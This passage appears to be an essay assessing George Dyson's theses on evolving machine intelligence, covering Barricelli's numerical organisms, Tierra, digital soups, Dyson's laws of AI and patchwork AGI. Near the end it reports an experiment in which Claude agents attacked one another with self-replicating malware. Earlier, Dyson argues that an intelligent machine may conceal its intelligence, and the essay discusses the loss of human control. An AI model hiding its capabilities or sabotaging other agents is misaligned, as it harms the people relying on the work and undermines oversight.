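In Barricelli's long runs, evolution kept ending within a few hundred generations because one primitive variety took over the whole ring. For example, once the pair (1, −1) has filled a ring with alternating 1s and −1s, each number lands only where others of the same value land. Different numbers never collide, so no mutations occur and the pattern repeats for ever. Barricelli called this "organized homogeneity". Changing the mutation norm often produced permanent disorder instead, apparently after the last surviving organism, a parasite, had starved.

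Barricelli found several remedies. In 1953 parasites consisting of a single number had overwhelmed more complex organisms by copying themselves several times in a generation, so he limited them to one copy per generation. Some then became harmless or even useful genes in larger organisms. He applied different mutation norms in different regions of the ring, so a pattern stable in one region might not be stable in the next. He also ran several universes with slightly different reproduction norms and exchanged segments of 50 to 100 numbers between them every 200 or 500 generations.

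With these remedies, a run in 1956 lasted 5,000 generations. By generation 1,000, the leading organisms consisted of multiples of 3. Around generation 1,100, the ring fell almost completely into disorder, and the same type spread again, either from a few survivors or from another universe. After generation 1,600, all the genes were multiples of 6. After generation 1,800, the organisms settled into a pattern that repeated every 72 genes and kept this length until the end of the run, while evolution slowed.

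Barricelli then made earlier and later organisms compete. He put the form from generation 1800 in one part of a ring and its descendant from generation 5000 in the other. The later form took over the whole ring within 27 generations. In a test with another type of organism, the form from generation 4000 displaced the one from generation 2500 in 35 generations. These tests are his best evidence of evolution, because they show that selection had improved something. But he reports only one trial of each contest, and each trial took place under the norms in which the winner had evolved.

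One result fits Barricelli's theory badly. During the run, two species merged into a composite whose genes came alternately from each. The composite survived for a long time beside its unmerged relatives, but after generation 4000 they eradicated it from every universe. Although single numbers did better in coalitions in these experiments, joining two coalitions into a larger one did not help, at least in this case.

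Most of the new varieties that spread arose through crossing, although mutations were much more frequent. Barricelli's explanation was that an organism can reach a state where changing any single gene weakens it, and only changing two or more at once can improve it. Mutation seldom makes two useful changes together, whereas crossing brings in several genes that already work. This is plausible, but his 1962 paper does not compare these results with a run without crossing. Such a run would be hard to arrange, because crossing follows from the same norms as reproduction. Crossing also needs partners that differ, and Barricelli kept supplying these when he exchanged segments.

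Barricelli admitted that he did not properly understand why his remedies worked. Later attempts to apply the same idea failed more often than not unless he reused the same combination of norms. In his Edge excerpt, Dyson quotes Barricelli's account of the remedies but leaves out this admission, which makes the experiments look more robust than they were.

### Numbers that played a game

The numbers in the ring only copied themselves. In biological terms, they had a genotype (the inherited instructions) but no phenotype (the body or behaviour that those instructions produce). Barricelli decided to give them "toy bricks to play with".

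Barricelli had his numerical organisms play Tac-Tix, a game by the Danish inventor Piet Hein in which players take turns removing neighbouring counters from a row or column. They played on a six-by-six board, and a program interpreted each organism's numbers as instructions for choosing moves. When two organisms competed to reproduce in the same place, the winner of a game reproduced. Barricelli began these experiments in 1959 on an IBM 704 computer at New York University and continued them at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1960.

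Play improved slightly but measurably over 2,300 generations. Parasites appeared here too. One never became good at the game and relied on its host to win the matches through which it spread to new hosts.

On Barricelli's scale of quality, a score of 1 matched the play he expected from someone in their first few games. He estimated that organisms might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours on the IBM 704, to pass it. In 1963 they reached that level on the much larger Atlas computer in Manchester, but only briefly and without improving further. Barricelli attributed this to tight limits on the number of instructions and the machine time that each organism could use.

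The Tac-Tix experiment is a better test than the ring because it measures skill separately from how many copies an organism leaves. In the ring, organisms were fit only in the sense that they spread. The experiment shows that selection among coalitions of numbers can produce some ability to solve a problem, but Barricelli chose the problem, and the ability stopped at about the level of a novice.

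### Living numbers, clever species

Barricelli wrote that his numbers were "not living, not in the sense commonly attributed to this term". He used biological words such as "gene" and "parasite" for mathematical concepts because they were easy to remember. Without a clear definition of life, he thought it pointless to ask whether numerical symbioorganisms were alive, and he preferred to ask whether living things were symbioorganisms.

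Barricelli denied that his numbers were models, "not any more than living organisms are models", but he put them in a wider class of self-reproducing structures to which living things might also belong. Cabinet's *Creative Evolution*, an essay on Barricelli, is therefore half right in saying he considered them "true organisms, not simply mathematical models of life".

Barricelli was much less careful about what such structures could become. He saw no reason why other symbioorganisms, given enough space and time, could not become as complex as life on Earth. He also thought that symbiogenesis had probably occurred on every planet or moon with enough interconnected self-sustaining chemical reactions. His only evidence for either claim was how easily simple patterns formed in his ring.

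Barricelli made a separate claim about collective intelligence in biological species. He argued that the rules of heredity organise the genes of a whole species into "a collective intelligence mechanism" that solves new problems quickly. This is the parallel search that Dyson calls intelligence. Many useful mutations can spread through a sexual population at the same time, and crossing later combines them in one individual. Following the statistician R. A. Fisher, Barricelli thought this could speed up adaptation several thousandfold. His results on crossing fit this argument, but, as with Dyson, whether the search counts as intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined.

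Dyson goes beyond what Barricelli's experiments support when he calls operating systems "complex numerical symbioorganisms" and writes that such organisms have "proliferated explosively" since the 1950s. To save memory, Barricelli's computer built an organism's game-playing routines only when it needed them and then deleted them. Dyson remarks that Barricelli "might as well have been describing" modern software, which people start and stop in the same way. This similarity in how programs use memory does not show that commercial software evolves as Barricelli's numbers did.

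Dyson's more interesting claim is that larger computers have removed a limit on Barricelli's organisms. In 1957 Barricelli wrote that computers could hold only a few thousand genes and so could develop nothing beyond "extremely primitive symbioorganisms". "Not so today," Dyson replies, since computers now offer numerical organisms "inexhaustible frontiers on which to grow". If a lack of memory held Barricelli's organisms back, later experiments on larger machines should have gone much further.

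### Tierra and the soups

Almost nobody built on Barricelli's work directly. Late in life he tried to overturn Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and he kept using punched cards long after his colleagues had stopped. Simen Gaure, who knew him in Oslo, told Dyson that he "balanced on a thin line between being truly original and being a crank". According to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life*, the philosopher Mark Bedau, editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, had still not heard of him in 2014. The journal published the English translation of his first paper in 2026.

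The best-known later system is Tierra, which the American ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990 and described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time while the computer introduced random errors. Parasites soon evolved that were little more than half as long. They had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites.

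Tierra is stronger evidence than the ring that code can evolve, because its organisms are real programs. Ray also did not have to build in any need for partners. But Tierra stalled too. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) reports that digital evolution typically produces a burst of novelty and then levels off. Researchers call the missing property open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things, which Barricelli had called unlimited evolution.

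Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one. They filled a "soup" with short random programs in a very small programming language, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and split it again. The programs could overwrite each other's code as they ran. In many of the runs, self-copying programs eventually appeared and took over the soup, although the researchers had not set copying as a goal. Ashford and colleagues consider the parallel with Barricelli close because the copiers arise from local interactions in both systems.

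The still newer soup in Richards's *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) also resembles the Tac-Tix experiments. It began with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. A program that correctly evaluated a polynomial, such as x² + 1, got more chances to interact with others. Copying and calculating evolved together, and the pressure to calculate favoured more compact ways of copying. When Richards gave different regions different polynomials, simple solutions became stepping stones to harder ones. This is a better result than Barricelli got from his game, and it supports his view that a varied environment helps, although Richards chose the polynomials himself.

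Memory was therefore not the only limit on Barricelli's organisms, and Dyson's larger frontiers were not enough. A more likely obstacle is that the rules never change. Barricelli's ring has fixed norms, and the 2024 soup has a fixed interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions. A living cell's machinery can also evolve, because genes help to build it. Ashford and colleagues suggest that artificial systems may need the same arrangement, but they have not shown that it would keep evolution going.

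They did test another of Barricelli's unfinished ideas, norms modelled on DNA, in which single strands grow, pair with matching strands and split. In 50 runs of 400 cycles each, pairing and splitting often led to repeated sequences of six to eight letters. Such sequences were rare when strands could only grow. The results show that these norms can copy longer sequences, but provide little evidence about whether evolution would continue.

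At the end of his career, Barricelli was still trying to overcome the obstacle. Taylor (2022), in *Barricelli's final paper on Artificial Life available here!*, describes a 1987 technical report in which Barricelli, then about seventy-five, discussed how to improve the system so that more complex organisms could evolve. He hoped for symbioorganisms "capable of developing a language and technology of their own", as he wrote in the report's title.

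## Does the argument hold, and how has it fared since 1997?

Reviewers mostly liked Dyson's history but were much less sure of his thesis. Willis Ware of RAND told the *Interesting People* mailing list in May 1997 that Paul Baran, whose network design the book covers, had written a glowing review of its accuracy. Suber knew of no other history of early thinking about machine intelligence as rich, but he called the thesis "important if true", a phrase a colleague of his writes on student papers. He found the idea plausible enough to want a proper argument for it, though he acknowledged that nobody might be able to give one yet.

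Mateosian, in IEEE Micro's *Darwin Among the Machines, Bebop Bytes Back* (1997), did not know whether the book had "an identifiable thesis". The closest he could find was Dyson's remark that human beings, nature and machines are players in the game of evolution, and that nature is probably on the side of the machines. It is hard to think of evidence that would show this remark to be false.

The most favourable scientist was Lynn Margulis, who wrote about the book in Times Higher Education. She accepted that living things evolve together with their extensions, such as nests, tools and machines. She retold a story about Dyson's five-year-old daughter, who watched a tape of Thomas Ray's digital organisms and insisted that they were not imaginary. Margulis agreed with the girl. Her support is stronger evidence about symbiosis than about computers, since she was a cell biologist and said she had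 no particular interest in the history of technology.

In *Book Review -- Darwin Among the machines*, Dusseault (1998) wanted "good analysis and strong conclusions" but found anecdotes instead. When she described the ideas to her friends, they immediately raised objections that Dyson had not addressed. The Independent's *Hypewatch* (1998) complained that Dyson had presented a history "shaped by politics and money" as a force of nature. That criticism is fair, but the column unfairly summarized his message as "Get happy! Go with the flow!", since Dyson had told Salon that protoplasmic life "ought to feel threatened by other forms of life".

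### Who writes the mutations?

Dyson replies that software, like DNA, needs a host. This answers the objection that people copy software, but not the objection that people design it. Genes mutate blindly, while programmers change code to make it work better.

The computer engineer Edward Lee has a better reply. In *The Coevolution*, Lee (2020) rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the idea that every aspect of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. He says people are the source of mutations, and that the technologies that reproduce best survive and then shape the people who alter them next. He compares his old pride in his software to pride in groceries he has carried home, when farmers, truckers and shop workers did nearly all the work. His few lines of code likewise depend on languages, compilers and online advice that other people provided.

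Selection does not require random variation, so Lee's version is coherent. But the more accurately programmers foresee what will work, the less selection explains. A spreadsheet suits accountants largely because its programmers knew what accountants do. Selection matters more where a hundred firms guess what will work and ninety fail. The relative importance of foresight and selection must differ from case to case, and neither Dyson nor Lee estimates it.

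Dusseault also objected that even if code evolves, it need not become intelligent. Plenty of things survive without intelligence, and people select computers for being useful. Dyson's later remarks partly support this objection. He said at Wake Forest in 2000 that successful code attracts money, which pays for more of that code. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code* (2012), he named advertising as the main driver and suggested that the most powerful algorithm on Earth was probably the one behind AdWords, Google's advertising system. Selection for getting people's attention does not obviously lead to intelligence. Dusseault's objection matters less now because people have proved willing to pay a great deal for machines that can reason.

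Dyson found his best example of code that spreads without being useful to its host in the basement where engineers had begun building von Neumann's computer. When he went back in 2005, the basement was the Institute's main server room, and one expensive server did nothing but keep out self-replicating code. Dyson concluded that Barricelli's experiment had been "a tremendous success". Computer worms do copy themselves, and the filters that stop some of them are a form of selection. But people write the worms and make most of the improvements to them.

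### Wires and minds

Andrew Leonard, who reviewed the book for Salon, found it "never clear" how routers, fast lines and large amounts of data would produce a new intelligent species. The brain shows that a whole can be intelligent when its parts are not, but this gives no reason to think that the Internet is such a whole.

The book hints at two mechanisms. Dyson expects most links on the web to fall into disuse and leave a valuable structure behind, as a growing brain prunes surplus neurons. He also expects that computer models of the world will eventually have to model themselves, and writes that, as far as anyone knows, "this is how consciousness evolves".

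Pruning is the more promising idea, because a brain strengthens some connections and drops others depending on the results. A network needs this kind of feedback and a problem to apply it to. Baran's stations had both, but the only problem they could solve was delivering messages. Similarly, an artificial neural network has all its connections before training, but their strengths are random and it can do nothing useful.

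By 2012 Dyson could point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading on the American stock market went wrong and large sums vanished and came back almost at once. He suggested that machines might be communicating all around us too fast for anyone to notice. The crash is good evidence of unplanned collective behaviour but poor evidence of collective intelligence, because the trading programs together did something that hardly any of their owners wanted.

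### A mind that keeps quiet

Cohen quotes Dyson's warning that there is no guarantee the network's mind will speak "in a language that we can understand". If people could not understand it, it is hard to see how anyone could discover that it did not exist. The book also defines emergent behaviour as "what's left after everything else has been explained". By that definition, nobody can ever explain emergent behaviour, because explaining a behaviour would show that it was not emergent.

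In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, a talk with discussion, Dyson (2019) made the problem worse by reversing the Turing test. He said the test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough "not to reveal its intelligence". He had once heard a mathematician use game theory to prove that God, if she exists, does better by staying hidden, and he thought people were in the same situation with AI. Caroline Jones, another participant, asked whether he meant that people should trust AI to be benign. Dyson said no, he was even more suspicious than Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He meant only that a lack of proof does not prove that something is absent. That is true, but a machine with no intelligence would also pass his test, because it has none to reveal.

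Dyson could have given a better answer by using his own definition of intelligence as efficient search. Anyone can measure how well a system solves a problem without understanding how it does so, and Barricelli did this when he scored his organisms' play at Tac-Tix. To test the claim about the Internet, someone would have to name a problem and show that the network solves it and that no single member could. Dyson does not name such a problem in the book.

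### From code to control

In 1997 Dyson expected intelligence to evolve from code. His essay *The Third Law* (Dyson, 2019) gives code a smaller role. He argues that nature uses digital code to store and copy genes but relies on analog computing, in nervous systems, for intelligence and control. Analog computing, as he uses the term, works through continuous quantities and the pattern of connections in a network, with no step-by-step program. A digital way to find the middle of a road is to measure its width and halve the number, to the nearest unit, while an analog way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half.

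Dyson thinks that large networks of digital machines now compute in an analog way. The overall flow of bits matters rather than any single bit, as with the flow of electrons in a vacuum tube. His clearest example is a live traffic map, which drivers get in exchange for reporting their speed and position. When cars slow down on one road, the map shows it, other drivers avoid that road, and their choices change the speeds on the map. The map starts to control the traffic it measures, without a central controller. He says the same of a social network, where people come to conduct the friendships that the network at first only recorded.

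The traffic map is a better example than anything Dyson had in 1997, because it includes both feedback and a problem to solve. But such a system is under more human control than Dyson suggests, because a company runs the servers, sets the rule for recommending routes and can change it overnight.

At the 2019 meeting, the computer designer Danny Hillis asked whether Dyson was making too much of the difference between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson said. Hillis argued that every system has to deal with noise, which analog systems do by filtering out some frequencies and digital systems do by disallowing in-between values, and that either kind can be as precise as one likes. Dyson had compared analog computing to a line, which still has infinitely many points when cut in half. Hillis answered that cutting an analog signal in half doubles the noise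 relative to the signal. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld added that reducing the fluctuations in an analog signal takes power.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist who works on quantum computing, said that Claude Shannon had settled the question in the 1940s. Shannon showed that a noisy channel with bandwidth B and signal-to-noise ratio S/N can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second, even though the signal is continuous.

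The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that the organisation of a system mattered more than whether it was analog or digital. Hillis complained that people use "analog" for several unrelated things. The word can mean that a quantity is continuous, that a device resembles what it computes (as a map does), or that an algorithm is part of a system's structure instead of being stored separately. Dyson's argument needs only the last meaning. None of the replies refutes his point that a nervous system contains no program for anyone to edit, but that point does not depend on continuity.

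### Three laws and a loophole

*The Third Law* gives three laws of artificial intelligence:

1. An effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Dyson calls this Ashby's law, after the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.
2. A complex system is its own simplest description. Dyson credits this to von Neumann.
3. A system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and one complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

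Ashby's own law is narrower than Dyson's version, requiring that a controller have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If ten disturbances each need a different response, a controller with five responses will fail against at least five of them. But a thermostat can keep a house warm without being as complex as the house. Dyson had already used the law in 1997, when he blamed the failure of centrally planned economies on planners' lack of attention to detail.

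Dyson gives no argument for the third law, and a possible counterexample appeared the year his book was published. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves in a way its programmers understood. If intelligence consists of efficient search, Deep Blue was intelligent to some degree.

The most valuable part of the essay is what Dyson calls the loophole in the third law, which is that people can build something without understanding it. Not knowing how minds work therefore doesn't prevent people from making one. He concludes that no amount of supervision by programmers and ethicists can close the loophole, and that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth." This goes too far if it means that nothing useful can be guaranteed, because engineers can limit what a machine has access to without knowing how it thinks.

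Loss of control is much more central to Dyson's 2019 essay than to his 1997 book, which is mainly about partnership between people and machines. He now says that people pay too much attention to the emergence of intelligence and should worry about "the emergence of control". He ends by predicting that nature will let people who want machines to control everything build a machine that controls them. Lee also thinks that people and machines evolve together, but concludes that people "never really had control".

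### The machines that arrived

A few companies built the leading AI systems of late 2026 deliberately and at great expense, which is not how Dyson expected AI to arise. In his Wake Forest talk, he described the classic goal of AI as a machine that sits on a desk and understands jokes, and said he had "grave doubts" that he would live to see one. He has lived to see chatbots explain jokes, and some models that can do so run on a desktop computer. He also said in the talk that an intelligence need not speak English, but these chatbots speak it fluently. The "domesticated" AI that companies sell came first, though in 2019 Dyson was still more interested in "wild AI".

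These models also did not come from competition among self-copying programs. During most of a language model's training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts billions of connection strengths to reduce the error. A single network improves step by step, without a population of rivals. Butler might have called this cunning rather than luck. Something like selection does happen among whole models and training methods, but people in laboratories choose what to copy and what to drop, based on what works.

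Dyson was right that people could build such things without understanding them. Engineers design the training, and some of the resulting abilities surprise them. An excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes the psychologist Michal Kosinski's tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, got 40% of the questions right. Its successor GPT-4 got 95%, although nobody had deliberately built the ability in. This is Dyson's loophole in practice, but today's models run on digital chips, not the analog machines he was waiting for. In his essay, he dismisses most earlier neural networks as digital "simulations" of the real thing.

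The collective part of Dyson's argument also holds up better than it first seems to. The models learned from text that vast numbers of people had put online, so those people did contribute to the new intelligence, mostly without knowing it, though more as its teachers than as parts of it.

### Networks of agents

Recent research on AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own, comes closer to Dyson's picture. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might have a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them,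 and then write the summary itself. Dividing the work this way can also be cheaper, because a specialist is often good enough and costs less than the best general model.

Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork AGI could form gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better system for assigning tasks, and that people might not recognise it immediately. Some of its parts could be human, and it would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the goals. This resembles Dyson's view of computer users as synapses between programs.

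Unlike Dyson, they say what to look for:

- groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields
- a rising rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities
- stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of data

These signs make the claim testable, at least for networks of agents. Tomašev and colleagues also think people can govern such a network. They propose markets for agents, separate from the open Internet, with human checks before anything the agents do affects the outside world. Dyson had hopes for markets too, and his book calls economic principles the only known way to evolve intelligent systems from unintelligent parts. But each agent in a patchwork AGI is already a capable trained model, so the whole system would be more like a company than a brain.

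The patchwork is still a hypothesis about future networks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes monitoring agent economies for signs of it. Part of the case for it has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single agent could write the financial report. The more one agent can do, the less likely it is that general intelligence will appear first in a group. But companies now run agents in large teams, so there are more groups in which it could appear.

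Connecting capable agents does not always make them more capable. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), the science-fiction writer David Brin quotes a press report of an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Three agents running Anthropic's model Claude, each of which could have done useful work alone, shared a software project. They had incompatible instructions, and nobody had told them about one another. Each assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they spent their effort attacking one another with "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Brin thinks agents will evolve by preying on one another unless people give them better incentives. The experiment involved competition and self-copying code, but the report mentions no improvement over generations, which evolution would require.

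Dyson now seems less worried about machines taking control than he was in 2019. According to the National Academies' *George Dyson*, a profile based on a visit to his home and workshop, his main concern is "Good AI". He fears it will work so well that people gradually hand over their judgment and curiosity to it. He gave much the same warning in 2000 at Wake Forest, where every student had a new laptop.
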